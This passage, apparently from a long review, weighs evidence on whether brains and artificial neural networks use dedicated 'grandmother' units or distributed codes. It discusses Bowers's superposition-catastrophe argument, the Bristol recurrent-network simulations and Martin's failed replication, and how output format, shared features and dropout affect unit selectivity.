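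This objection is especially strong for the Aniston cells, because Bowers's theory concerns visual recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally have no trouble perceiving images. *Grandmother cells: Much ado about nothing* extends the argument to the visual cortex. It cites a monkey study in which leaving the category-specific neurons out of the analysis did not reduce how well the rest could categorise pictures, and adds that no known patient has lost the ability to recognise just one familiar object. Neither point is decisive. The first shows that other cells carry the same information, as with the sentiment unit. The second would be expected if each familiar thing has many scattered copies, because an injury would be unlikely to remove all the copies of one thing and spare the rest.

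According to Plaut and McClelland, Bowers suggested that the estimated 50 to 150 items might all be images of the same person. They replied that $a$ is a fraction of distinct things, so for a dedicated neuron $a = 1/U$, where $U$ is the number of things the system represents. With $a$ at 0.2% or more, $U$ could be at most 500, far fewer than the number of things a person knows. But Waydo and colleagues had mentioned that the neurons might belong to a memory system that keeps track of only a few hundred things at a time, perhaps because they are recent. If so, a value of 0.54% would fit neurons that each stood for one of about 185 things.

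The deepest disagreement is over what counts as a single entity. Plaut and McClelland note that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a set of entities. For example, the letter units in the reading model are localist for letters but distributed for words. They also ask what the set would be in a brain. Nobody has a neuron for the particular piece of toast they ate this morning, because they encountered it only once. But a neuron for toast in general cannot distinguish kinds of toast, and however finely a theorist divides the categories, some further distinction will sometimes matter.

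*The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* argues that Bowers's theory requires dedicated neurons only for familiar things that a person can tell apart. On this theory, a tulip cell identifies a tulip, and how a particular tulip looks may depend on which other cells are active at every level of the visual system. This is coherent, but it means the brain represents the particular tulip by a pattern over many cells.

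The restriction to familiar things also affects which experiments can test the theory. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported that neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex each encoded one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space" rather than responding to individual human faces. About 200 of these neurons together could identify a face. Bowers objects that the faces were unfamiliar to the monkeys, so no theory predicted dedicated cells for them. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same objection more generally in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. Bowers is right that the study cannot refute his version of the theory, but it does show that a brain can identify faces without a cell for each one.

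In *A theory of the brain*, Roy (2012) argues for the localist side from a different definition, under which a cell is localist if its activity has a meaning by itself. His most striking evidence is a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues, in which epilepsy patients saw two superimposed pictures and tried to bring one into full view by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the pictures according to the firing of four neurons, each selective for a different picture. Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. But the computer only had to decide between two known pictures, so a neuron that also responded to 100 other things would have worked equally well, provided the competing picture was not one of them.

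Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, put grandmother cells, localist codes and distributed codes on one continuum and thought that real data did not support sharp categories. They expected different brain areas to lie at different points along this continuum. Roy cites a neuron from their paper that fired for a spider and a snake but for no other animal. The neuron could represent two concepts or a single one, such as "frightening animal", and the recording does not show which.

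### Why selective cells might be useful

If some brain areas have much more selective cells than others, the useful question is what those areas need them for. Bowers and colleagues trace one answer to David Marr, who proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus uses very sparse codes to learn quickly without damaging older memories. The mechanism is easiest to see in a single output $y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, a weighted sum of activations. To correct an error $e$ on a new pattern $\mathbf{x}_B$, a standard learning rule adds $\eta e\,\mathbf{x}_B$ to the weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The output for an old pattern $\mathbf{x}_A$ then shifts by

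$$\eta e\,(\mathbf{x}_A\cdot\mathbf{x}_B),$$

which is zero if the two patterns have no active units in common. If each pattern activates a random half of the units, about half of the units active for one are also active for the other. If each activates 0.5% of them, the overlap falls to about one in 200.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly built this idea into the theory of complementary learning systems. In this theory, the hippocampus learns fast with sparse, selective codes, and the cortex learns slowly with overlapping codes that let it generalise. The theory predicts that artificial networks whose codes overlap less will forget less when they have to learn items rapidly, one after another, but not that networks will develop such codes on their own. Connectionist networks with distributed codes often forget old items when they learn new ones quickly, a failure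 known as catastrophic interference. The pressure to learn fast therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce sparse codes, and the hippocampus presumably has some built-in way to maintain them.

The theory also does not explain selective cells in the cortex, such as the hand cell. Bowers and colleagues propose that the cortex needs them to hold several items in short-term memory without a superposition catastrophe. If so, a recurrent network trained to hold several items at once should develop more selective units than the same network trained on one item at a time. Bowers and colleagues reject the idea that the cortex has separate codes for memory and for generalisation, because people can read invented words such as "blap", "dram" and "samp" and then repeat all three.

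Another hypothesis is that selective codes save energy, because a neuron uses energy each time it fires a spike (an electrical pulse). If so, penalising activity during training should change the code, though the most direct effect would be on activation sparsity, not on selectivity.

### Cells that mix variables

The prefrontal cortex, which helps animals follow rules and plan, seems to be organised differently. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that saw two objects in sequence and then had to either recognise or reproduce the sequence. Many neurons' responses to combinations of object, order and task differed from the sum of the separate effects of each. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity.

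A small example shows why responding to a combination of features might be useful. Suppose an animal must press a lever only if it sees picture A under rule 1 or picture B under rule 2. Let unit $p$ be 1 for picture A and 0 for B, and unit $r$ be 1 for rule 1 and 0 for rule 2. A readout $w_1p + w_2r + c$ must be positive when both units are 1 and when both are 0, so the sum of those two values, $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, must be positive. The readout must be negative in the other two cases, but its values there have the same sum, so no weights can work. If a third unit $m = pr$ responds only to picture A under rule 1, the readout $1 - 2p - 2r + 4m$ is positive when the animal should press and negative when it should not. A unit that merely added $p$ and $r$ would not help.

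Rigotti and colleagues found that the prefrontal population had enough of these combined responses to support a very large number of such classifications. When the monkeys made mistakes, the population supported far fewer, although its activity still showed which objects they had seen. This link with errors suggests that the animals use the combined responses, but it is a correlation.

The hypothesis predicts that networks will develop mixed units when later layers must combine variables in many ways. It argues less strongly against dedicated units than it seems to, because unit $m$, though mixed with respect to picture and rule, is dedicated to their conjunction. Having one such unit for every combination would also allow every classification. With many variables, this would take a great many units, so the case for messier mixing depends on a shortage of units as well as on the need for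 flexibility.

### Selectivity in artificial networks and in human cortex

We can learn about the brain by testing these hypotheses in artificial networks only if selectivity is comparable in the two. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, searched 35 trained image networks for units that responded more to faces, bodies or scenes than to every other category, using test pictures from human brain-scanning studies. The trained networks had such units, but none of the 20 untrained networks had them for all three categories.

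They then compared the units with the brain regions that prefer the same categories, using scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. For each photograph, they averaged the response over a brain region or over a network's selective units. After correction for noise, the face region's responses in different people had a median correlation of 0.98, and the body and scene regions agreed just as closely. Even the best network's correlations were 0.25 to 0.32 lower than the human ones. In many cases, a different region of the human brain resembled the corresponding region more than the network's selective units did. For example, the body region could be more similar to the face region than a network's face-selective units were.

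Some of the differences are easy to interpret. Face-selective units exaggerated the distinction between human and animal faces. People in a scene strongly suppressed the response of the human scene region but had less effect on the scene-selective units. The choice of test pictures also changed which units in a network counted as selective. Dipani and Ratan Murty also used whole layers to predict the brain responses. Removing the selective units made little difference to the predictions, but using only those units made them substantially worse.

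This is partly because the criterion for selectivity is weak. A unit that is active for everything but slightly more for faces, like Y in the earlier quotation example, can meet it. The brain data are also limited because each point in a scan reflects the combined activity of many thousands of neurons. The study therefore compares the average behaviour of selective populations and cannot show whether any neuron in the face region is dedicated to a particular person.

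Given these results, face-selective units in a network that learned to label photographs are not good evidence that the human face region developed for the same reason, although this argument is common. If controlled experiments show that networks reliably develop more selective units when they must hold more items in memory at once, memory load becomes a possible cause of selectivity in the brain. Neuroscientists can then check whether selective cells are most common where the brain must also hold several items at once. The 35 networks could not be used to test this idea because they processed single images. Dipani and Ratan Murty list recurrent processing among the constraints that might make network selectivity more like the brain's.

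## Recurrence and holding several items in memory

If short-term memory makes some cortical cells selective, a recurrent network should develop more dedicated units when it must hold seven words at once than when it handles the same words one at a time. Researchers at the University of Bristol have made this comparison twice, with conflicting results.

### From ambiguous blends to dedicated units

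Frank Rosenblatt described the superposition catastrophe in 1961, before it had that name. A network might have four hidden units: one for triangles, one for squares, one for any shape in the upper half of the visual field and one for any shape in the lower half. A lone triangle at the top turns on "triangle" and "upper", which is unambiguous. A triangle above a square and a square above a triangle both turn on all four units, so the rest of the network can't distinguish the two scenes.

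The ambiguity arises even though each of Rosenblatt's units is dedicated to one property. To avoid it, the network would need units dedicated to whole items, such as "triangle in the upper half", because it has to keep those items apart.

Bowers and three colleagues turned the catastrophe into an explanation of selective neurons in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014). Their argument has four steps:

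1. Short-term memory requires a network to keep several items active at once in the same set of units.
2. If each item is a pattern over many shared units, the combined pattern is often ambiguous.
3. A network that learns to recall the items must therefore find a code whose combinations stay distinct.
4. Dedicated units provide such a code, so training should produce more of them as the number of items grows.

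The argument is weakest on how often shared patterns produce an ambiguous blend. Suppose three units represent words A, B and C by the patterns (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), so each unit serves two words. If activations add up, A and B together give (1,2,1), A and C give (2,1,1), and B and C give (1,1,2). All three pairs are distinct, and $(u_1+u_2-u_3)/2$ equals 1 when A is present and 0 when it is not. The catastrophe occurs in this example only if the units also saturate. If they can't go above 1, every pair gives (1,1,1).

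More generally, if there are no more words than units, a network can use patterns none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Every set of words then has a different total, so a network with 200 units would not need dedicated units to distinguish sets drawn from 30 words, provided that activations added up. With 300 words, distinct totals are no longer guaranteed for every set, but small sets can still have them.

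*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) derives how accurately an item can be retrieved from a sum of random distributed patterns. It covers recurrent networks with saturating units, in which older items fade first. *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* shows that linear recurrent networks can store long sequences in their current activations, and that networks with more units can store longer ones. Both papers study networks with designed or random connections, so their results prove that good distributed codes exist but not that training will find them.

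A network might also avoid having several patterns active at once. Bowers and colleagues mention models that store a list in their connection weights and reactivate one item at a time, and a proposal that the brain alternates rapidly between patterns. They fairly describe these as ways of sidestepping the superposition catastrophe, but the cortex could sidestep it in the same ways.

### Botvinick and Plaut's memory model

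The Bristol simulations built on a 2006 model by Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut that performed a standard test of short-term memory. The network received a list of letters one at a time, then had to reproduce them in order. It had an input unit and an output unit for each letter, an extra input unit to signal that recall should begin, and 200 recurrent hidden units that had to store the whole list.

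Botvinick and Plaut accepted that the blends in the hidden layer could be ambiguous. They argued that the network handled this by favouring whichever sequence was most likely given its training, and that this was enough to match human performance. Their evidence indicated that the hidden code was distributed.

Bowers objected that this solution's bias towards familiar sequences works against unfamiliar ones, yet people can easily repeat "blip-blap". In 2009 he and two colleagues trained a version of the model on patterns for 25 letters and then tested it on a new letter, which it nearly always failed to recall. Botvinick and Plaut replied with a version trained on 999 of 1,000 possible syllables, which could recall the remaining one. Neither side had yet established what kind of code the successful network used.

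### The 2014 simulations

In the 2014 study, Bowers and his colleagues kept the 200 hidden units but no longer required the network to recall the order. Combining ten opening consonants, ten vowels (some were pairs such as "ou") and ten closing consonants gave them 1,000 possible words. The network saw one word per step. After the last word, it had to turn on the output units for all the words in the list. Separate networks learned lists of one, three, five or seven words.

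With a vocabulary of 30 words, every network reached 100% accuracy, and many had units dedicated to single words. The team counted a unit as dedicated if its Bowers selectivity was above 0.5. Networks had more of these units when the lists were longer or when the words overlapped more in the input format. In the most demanding condition, the average network had dedicated units for 21 of the 30 words.

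With 300 words, more than the number of hidden units, the team found no word units but did find units dedicated to letters.

| Words per list | Final accuracy | Letter units (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

The rise from 0 to 28 letter units is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it is too large to be noise and the networks differed only in how many words they had to hold in memory. But the number of letter units did not increase between five words and seven, even though the ambiguity got much worse and accuracy fell sharply.

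Letter units can't fully solve this task either, for the reason Rosenblatt's example illustrates. If the list is "ban" and "cis", the active letters are b, c, a, i, n and s. The same letters spell "bas" and "cin", "bin" and "cas", or "bis" and "can". For seven words with no letters in common, there are $7! \times 7!$, or about 25 million, ways to combine the letters into words. The vocabulary contains 30% of the possible words, so roughly 5,500 of these combinations would consist entirely of vocabulary words. If the letter units were only on or off, the network would have to store which letters belong together somewhere else.

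The measurements were also limited because the team tested each unit only on single words, even in networks trained on lists. A unit dedicated to a letter would have to respond to it in the same way at every position in a list. A unit that responds to every word containing "n" when the word is presented alone might respond to something else when the word comes fourth in a list.

### The follow-up: new words and ablation

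In their later paper, Bowers and colleagues again studied recall in order, and tested whether a network could also recall words it had not been trained on. The output layer now represented each word with three letter units, so the network could in principle produce all 1,000 words. They trained the network on 30 or 300 words, either one at a time or in lists of up to nine.

| Training | Recall of new words | Letter units (average of five reruns) |
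|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 81% | 0 |
| 300 words, one at a time | 100% | 0 |
| 30 words, in lists | almost none | 0 |
| 300 words, in lists | nearly as good as for familiar words | 12.4 |

The network trained on 30 words one at a time could recall most new words, so the small vocabulary doesn't explain why the list-trained network couldn't. Bowers and colleagues think that holding lists forced that network to adopt the bias towards familiar words. With 300 words, there were too many plausible lists for the bias to help, so the network had to learn letter units, which, as a side effect, let it recall new words.

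This interpretation fits the table, but it narrows the original claim. Bowers and colleagues trained both list networks until they recalled half of all six-word lists. The small-vocabulary network therefore held as many words as the large-vocabulary one, even though its code was fully distributed. Memory load led to dedicated units only when the vocabulary was also large. But the 2014 networks developed word units with a vocabulary of just 30 words. Their output had one unit per word, so output format may matter as well.

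Bowers and colleagues also tested whether difficult training alone could produce letter units. They trained four networks, with 100, 50, 25 and 10 hidden units, on single words from the large vocabulary. None developed a unit above the 0.5 threshold, although the smallest needed 10 million trials, compared with 15 million for the network trained on lists. When they reran earlier models, the two that could recall new syllables had 18 and 12 units above the threshold, and the two that failed with new letters, or couldn't generalise at all, had none.

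To test whether the network needed its letter units, the team removed them one at a time. In one network, 33 units had a selectivity above 0.1 or below −0.1. Four of these responded to everything except one letter. For each of the other 29, the team predicted that the network would fail on words containing the unit's letter. It failed on 25% of those words on average, and on almost no words without the letter. So the units contributed to recalling their own letters, much more than a random unit would.

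On average, however, the network depended less on its most selective units than on moderately selective ones. Across the published results, removing a unit with a selectivity of 0.5 or more caused an average of 16% of the predicted failures, compared with 33% for units between 0.1 and 0.5. Removing one "i" unit with a selectivity of 0.99 had no effect, while removing another with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an "i". Duplicate units can explain some cases like this, but not those of "n", "x" and "z", which each had a single highly selective unit that the network could do without. As Bowers and colleagues acknowledge for "x", the network probably had a distributed code for the letter as well.

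The ablation tests also used words presented one at a time. They show that letter units help the network produce letters, but the theory is about keeping several words apart, and testing it would require removing the units while the network is holding a list.

### Martin's failed replication

Martin repeated the 2014 task with the same vocabularies and list lengths, 200 sigmoid units, and the input format that had produced the most dedicated units. He trained five networks in each condition and tested every unit at every position in the list. He also used much looser thresholds of 0.1 for words and anything above zero for letters.

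In his first experiment, the networks were about as accurate as the originals, but none of their units reached a selectivity of 0.5. The highest was 0.26 for a word and 0.17 for a letter. List length had no significant effect on the number of selective units, and there were almost none with the large vocabulary.

Ivan Vankov, who had run the original simulations, suggested that the optimiser and the starting weights might be responsible. Martin ran a second experiment with the original starting weights and updated the weights after every list, as the original team had. The highest scores rose to 0.47 for words and 0.41 for letters. But the first position gives the fairest comparison with the 2014 simulations, because no earlier word can affect the response. With 30 words, the number of word-selective units at that position was 39, 38, 43 and 39 for lists of one, three, five and seven words.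 With 300 words, no unit at that position separated words containing a particular letter from words without it, whatever the list length.

Several differences between the studies remained:

| | 2014 study | Martin's first experiment | Martin's second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | LENS | Keras | Keras |
| Optimiser | LENS's own form of momentum | Adam | Adam with AMSGrad |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.0025 |
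| Starting weights | evenly spread from −1 to 1 | mostly within 0.2 of zero | evenly spread from −1 to 1 |
| Weight updates | after each list | after 32 lists | after each list |
| Hidden activations before a list | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Input unit that signals recall | yes | no | no |
| End of training | after a fixed number of lists | when improvement stopped, or at a limit | when improvement stopped, or at a limit |
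| Accuracy, seven words from 300 | 20% | 29% | 36% |
| Highest selectivity | at least 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Martin could not remove all of these differences. When he combined the original form of momentum, starting weights and hidden activations in Keras, the networks did not learn the task at all. His experiments therefore show that the 2014 result does not generalise to similar networks, but not that it was a mistake.

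A third experiment used LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, a recurrent design in which learned gates control what each unit stores, forgets and passes on. These networks recalled 98% of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, compared with 20% for the 2014 networks. No unit in any of them reached a selectivity of 0.1 for a word, and with the large vocabulary, none was selective for a letter even by the loosest threshold. A network can therefore avoid the superposition catastrophe without dedicated units.

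Martin then measured untrained networks. With the large starting weights, they had an average of 20 word-selective units, compared with 22 after training in the second experiment. With the smaller weights from the first experiment, the averages were 7 before training and 9 after. The most selective unit in the project, with a score of 0.498, belonged to an untrained network, which could not recall anything.

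Large starting weights have this effect because they spread out a unit's responses. Each word turns on nine input units. If the weights range evenly from −1 to 1, the totals that reach a hidden unit have a standard deviation of about 1.7, and the sigmoid maps totals one standard deviation either side of zero to 0.15 and 0.85. With the smaller weights, those activations are about 0.38 and 0.62, so one word's activation can't differ as much from the others'. A small vocabulary also helps, because three words that share a letter are more likely to outrank the other 27 by chance than 30 words are to outrank the other 270.

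Chance can't explain the letter units reported in 2014, though. They appeared with the large vocabulary, where Martin's untrained networks had practically none, and the single-word networks with the same kind of starting weights had none. The units must therefore have developed during training on lists. The large starting weights may have made highly selective solutions easier to reach, as Martin suggests, but his second experiment shows that such weights aren't enough to produce these units.

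Only about a third of the selective units in Martin's first experiment preferred the same word or letter at every position in the list. The others became less selective or switched to something else. If the 2014 networks behaved similarly, many of their "letter detectors" detected a letter only in the first word.

### How recurrent networks keep items apart without dedicated units

Networks may hold several items in memory partly by using units that change their preference during a list. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) describes networks trained to report the orientations of two lines that appeared one after the other. The networks stored both orientations in the same units without interference, along sets of directions at right angles to each other. Over time, the units changed which orientation they preferred. The connections indicated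 that this happened because the network moved its memory of the first line to a different set of directions while it encoded the second.

*Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) examines tasks that require a network to store and combine several variables. Trained networks consistently developed the same kind of circuit. Building on this finding, the researchers devised an algorithm that defines new axes for the hidden layer. These axes revealed the hidden neurons that store and combine the variables.

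The mathematics is simplest if the recurrent layer has no activation function. At each step, such a layer multiplies its activations by a matrix $W$ and adds the new input $x_t$ along a direction $\mathbf{w}_0$. Its activations are then

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \sum_{s} x_{t-s}\,\mathbf{w}_s, \qquad \mathbf{w}_s = W^s\mathbf{w}_0.$$

An input that arrived $s$ steps ago lies along $\mathbf{w}_s$, so its direction changes at each step. The layer adds identical copies of a pattern only if $W$ leaves the pattern unchanged.

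Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, trained networks of this kind to output each input again after a delay of $k$ steps. At any moment, the network has to remember $k+1$ inputs. If it has fewer units than that, the directions must overlap, and the output can go wrong in two ways. An old input can partly register as the one that is due now. Two inputs can also combine into something that looks like a third input that never occurred, which is very close to the superposition catastrophe. The part of the average error that comes from such combinations is

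$$p^2\mu^2\sum_{s\neq s'}(\mathbf{w}_y\cdot\mathbf{w}_s)(\mathbf{w}_y\cdot\mathbf{w}_{s'}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that an input is present at a given step, $\mu$ is its average size and $\mathbf{w}_y$ is the direction that the output reads. Because this term contains $p^2$, while the error from single inputs contains only $p$, combinations matter much less when inputs are rare. A network that is mostly holding one thing at a time has little reason to guard against blends.

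Sharma and colleagues' linear networks with two units arranged the directions in a spiral, in which older inputs rotated and shrank until they vanished. With a ReLU at the output, a network can also move inputs that aren't currently needed to the side where the output would be negative, so that the ReLU removes them. More memory demand led to more overlap, the reverse of what Bowers's argument predicts. But networks with two units had none to spare for individual inputs, and nothing in a linear recurrent layer favours directions that line up with single units. The study explains how a network can hold more inputs than it has units, but leaves open how a network with enough units would store them.

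In a 2024 position paper, Max Garagnani raised a different objection, arguing that both Bristol studies made the task too easy because their training included combined items throughout. People can imagine an apple with a car even if they have never seen the two together, so he thinks a network should have to combine items that it learned separately.

Standard networks do badly on that test. In *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani trained small networks without recurrence on single patterns, then presented two patterns at once. The networks were supposed to produce both outputs, but their average accuracy was 36%. The researchers blame backpropagation, which gives every connection some role in every pattern.

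Garagnani's alternative network has six areas in a brain-like arrangement and learns by strengthening connections between units that are active together. In his simulations, each item acquired its own group of strongly connected units, with little overlap between groups, and two groups could be active at once without interfering. By the definitions used here, this is close to a localist code with many copies of each unit. The result supports Bowers's conclusion that separate units suit short-term memory. However, the groups formed while the network was learning items one at a time, so they resulted from the learning rule and the wiring rather than the pressure of holding several items.

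The objection is only partly convincing. In the follow-up by Bowers and colleagues, the large-vocabulary network recalled words it had never seen in any training list. However, it had practised on lists of other words, so it had learned in general to hold several words at once, though not those particular combinations.

### Long-range units in language models

LSTM networks trained on ordinary text seem to offer more natural evidence for the memory hypothesis. Andrej Karpathy and his colleagues (2016) trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or the Linux source code. They found units that were active only inside quotations, brackets or "if" statements, and one that appeared to count down to the end of the line. Some networks kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed errors back through only 100. Most units had no clear interpretation,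 and the team did not explain how it chose which features to look for.

In 2019 Yair Lakretz and colleagues used ablation to study how a network matches verbs to their subjects. To predict "greets" in "the boy near the cars greets the girl", the network has to retain the information that "boy" is singular, despite the plural "cars" in between. They found one unit that tracked singular subjects, another that tracked plural ones, and others that stayed active from the subject to its verb. Removing the number units made the network much worse at sentences like this one, but not at those where the verb immediately follows the subject, which a distributed code seems to have handled. This is better evidence that dedicated units are functionally important than anything in the word-list studies.

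A unit that tracks a quotation holds one fact for a long time, whereas the superposition argument concerns many facts at the same moment. The two are related because a network has to process hundreds of other characters while it remembers an open quotation. But neither team varied the number of things to remember, so their results can't separate the effect of that number from the effects of duration or the LSTM's design.

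The LSTM's design is a plausible cause, because each unit has its own gates. A single unit can hold a value almost unchanged by keeping its "forget" gate open while the units around it update. If the same fact were spread over fifty units, preserving it would depend on the gates of all fifty. This could make long-lasting facts more likely to be stored in single units. This explanation doesn't conflict with Martin's LSTM results, since his lists lasted at most seven steps and he measured the units' outputs rather than their stored values.

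Other studies of character-level LSTM networks found units selective for things that take hardly any memory to detect, such as a space or the end of a familiar word. Long-range memory is evidently not the only cause of selective units in these networks. In one study, researchers could interpret 40 of 256 units.

### Is recurrence or memory load the cause?

Recurrence alone is not enough to produce dedicated units. Martin's LSTM networks relied on it to recall seven words from 300, yet had no letter units. Recurrence isn't necessary either, since some networks without it, such as Martin's iris networks, have highly selective units.

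The evidence for memory load is stronger. In the 2014 study and its follow-up, networks developed letter units when they learned lists but not when they learned single words, and this result held across five reruns and a control for difficulty. The follow-up used no momentum, so its version of the effect can't depend on the unusual optimiser used in 2014. Martin did not test the follow-up's task of recalling words in order, and his findings don't directly contradict the follow-up's results.

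But load can't be the whole cause, because it had no effect in any of Martin's experiments. The task may have been easy enough for his LSTM networks that they didn't need dedicated units, but his simple recurrent networks had no letter units either, and they were only slightly more accurate than the 2014 networks on the hardest lists. The most likely explanation is that load sometimes leads a network to develop dedicated units, if its starting weights and optimiser allow it to learn them and the vocabulary consists of parts that are useful to detect. Otherwise, the network learns a distributed solution that works equally well.

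Short-term memory is therefore a possible but poorly supported explanation for selective cells in the cortex. The most useful experiment would be to rerun the original LENS simulations, changing one setting at a time until the letter units disappear. It would also involve recording from units at every list position and removing them while the network holds a list.

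## Task structure, output format and noise in small networks

Dedicated units also appear in networks with no recurrence and no list to remember, where memory load can't explain them. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) looked for other causes by generating artificial data and changing one property at a time.

### A feature shared by the whole class

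The network had to sort 500 strings, each 500 bits long, into ten classes of 50 strings. Each class had its own block of 50 bits, which were all ones in every member of that class. A random third of each member's other 450 bits were also ones. The networks had one hidden layer, normally of sigmoid units. In the standard version, the correct output for each class was an arbitrary pattern over 50 output units, half of them on, so the output layer did not have a unit for each class.

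All the networks learned the task perfectly. Gale and colleagues counted a hidden unit as dedicated if its Bowers selectivity was above 0.05, and they included units that responded to everything except one class. Usually 0–10% of the hidden units qualified. The threshold was a tenth of the 0.5 the Bristol group had used for recurrent networks, and the two example units scored only 0.12 and −0.2. The dedicated units separated a class perfectly, but many did so by a small margin.

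A hidden unit can detect a class by adding up the values in that class's block, where every member of the class has 50 ones. The other 450 inputs have about 17 ones there on average, and the highest count among them is usually about 26. To test whether dedicated units depended on this shared feature, the researchers changed a random fraction of the block to zeros in each member of the class. With 500 hidden units, their fitted curve falls from about 21 dedicated units to 11 when 10% of the block is zeroed, and it approaches zero at around 40%.

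At 40% corruption, class members still have about 30 ones in the block, nearly twice the average for other inputs. But the gap between class members and the other input with the most ones has shrunk from about 24 to 4. A unit that sums the block would still be informative, but it could easily fail a test that requires perfect separation by some margin. The experiment is good evidence that dedicated units need a shared feature, though a more lenient measure might have shown a more gradual decline.

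The number of dedicated units also rose when there were fewer examples per class, and rose sharply when the random part of the input contained fewer 1s. Gale and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut is more efficient when a class is small. Another possible reason is that the test is easier to pass with fewer examples, because there are fewer chances for one stray response to spoil the separation.

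### One-hot outputs

When the researchers switched to one-hot outputs, very few dedicated hidden units remained. They had avoided one-hot outputs in the standard version because they worried that an output unit for each class would induce similar units in the hidden layer. They suggest that a network needs only a few dedicated units and has less need to develop them if the output layer already provides some.

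This explanation lacks a mechanism, because training adjusts the hidden weights to reduce errors whatever code the output layer uses. A plausible mechanism is that when the output pattern is arbitrary, it helps to identify the class first and then produce the pattern, and only the hidden layer can do the first step. With a one-hot output, the output units can identify the class themselves by combining many unselective hidden units.

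Other experiments suggest that the effect is not general. Martin used one-hot outputs with similar 500-element inputs. In one of his networks, which had ten hidden ReLU units, three of the nine active units separated a class perfectly. Their Bowers selectivities were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.15, all above the 0.05 threshold. This is a single, very small network, but it shows that dedicated units can form with one-hot outputs.

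The 2014 study of recurrent networks and its follow-up seem to show the reverse pattern, since dedicated word units developed only in the 2014 study, which had one output unit per word. The two studies also differed in other ways, so they don't establish an opposite effect. But the claim that one-hot outputs suppress dedicated units is currently based on one kind of artificial data. The 2018 team used that claim to predict that dedicated units would be rare in the last hidden layer of deep networks, but that layer was the most selective in Martin's four-layer networks.

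### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's hidden units at each training step, usually to stop the network from relying too heavily on details of its training data. Gale and colleagues trained hundreds of networks with different amounts of dropout.

| Units dropped at each step | Networks | Mean number of dedicated units | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 8–34 |
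| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 0–125 |

They argue that dedicated units protect against this noise. With 20% dropout, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information at every step, whereas a single dedicated unit is unaffected four times out of five. Duplicate units can represent the concept when that unit is dropped.

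But 20% is the only level at which the number of dedicated units fell. The fall is small, but with this many networks it is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The argument also compares two codes that lose the same amount on average. A code with a single dedicated unit loses everything a fifth of the time, so the protection comes from duplicate units, and a distributed code can have spare units too.

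A better argument is that dropout can mix up concepts in a distributed code. In the earlier example of two rotated concepts, $0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2$ gave the strength of A exactly. If dropout removes $u_2$, the reading becomes

$$0.8u_1 = 0.64a - 0.48b,$$

so it now depends on B as well. If A has several dedicated units, losing some of them weakens the reading but never mixes B into it. This would give dropout a specific reason to favour dedicated units, and the reason gets stronger as more units drop out. It doesn't explain the dip at 20%.

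Even at 90% dropout, the networks can't have relied on dedicated units alone. They had about seven per class, and dropout would remove all seven in 48% of training steps. Dropout above 50% is unusual because it slows training. At the typical 20% to 50%, the average changed by only about two units in either direction, so dropout probably isn't an important cause of dedicated units in ordinary networks.

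### Arbitrary mappings

If dedicated units depend on a feature shared within a class, they should be rare when the members of a class have nothing in common. Many psychologists expected them to be more common in such cases. They distinguished systematic mappings, in which similar inputs have similar outputs, from arbitrary ones, such as the mapping from faces to names. A distributed code tends to represent similar inputs in similar ways, which makes it harder to link "cat" and "cot" to unrelated meanings. The network could avoid this problem by keeping its internal patterns for the two words completely separate, most simply by giving each word its own unit. Max Coltheart and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2001, when they gave their model of reading aloud a unit for each word to handle irregular spellings such as "pint".

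Vankov and Bowers tested this expectation with three simulations in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* (2017). In the first, networks learned between 100 and 1,000 random pairs of input and output patterns. They varied the number of pairs, the number of hidden units and the share of active inputs, and found no unit with selectivity above 0.3 in any of 36 conditions. In the second, the networks sorted patterns into 50 categories of ten, with varying degrees of similarity within and between categories, and again no unit had selectivity above 0.3.

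The third simulation used 400 photographs of 40 people. The networks learned no dedicated units when each photograph had its own output pattern, but they learned an average of six units dedicated to particular people when all ten photographs of a person shared an output pattern. Vankov and Bowers could not explain the difference between the simulations. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, asked whether the shared outputs or the images were responsible.

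The later work on shared features suggests that both were necessary. Photographs of one person have something in common, and the shared output trains the network to use it. This doesn't explain why the second simulation found nothing even when members of a category were very similar. The threshold of 0.3 may have been too high, because it would have excluded both example units in the 2018 study.

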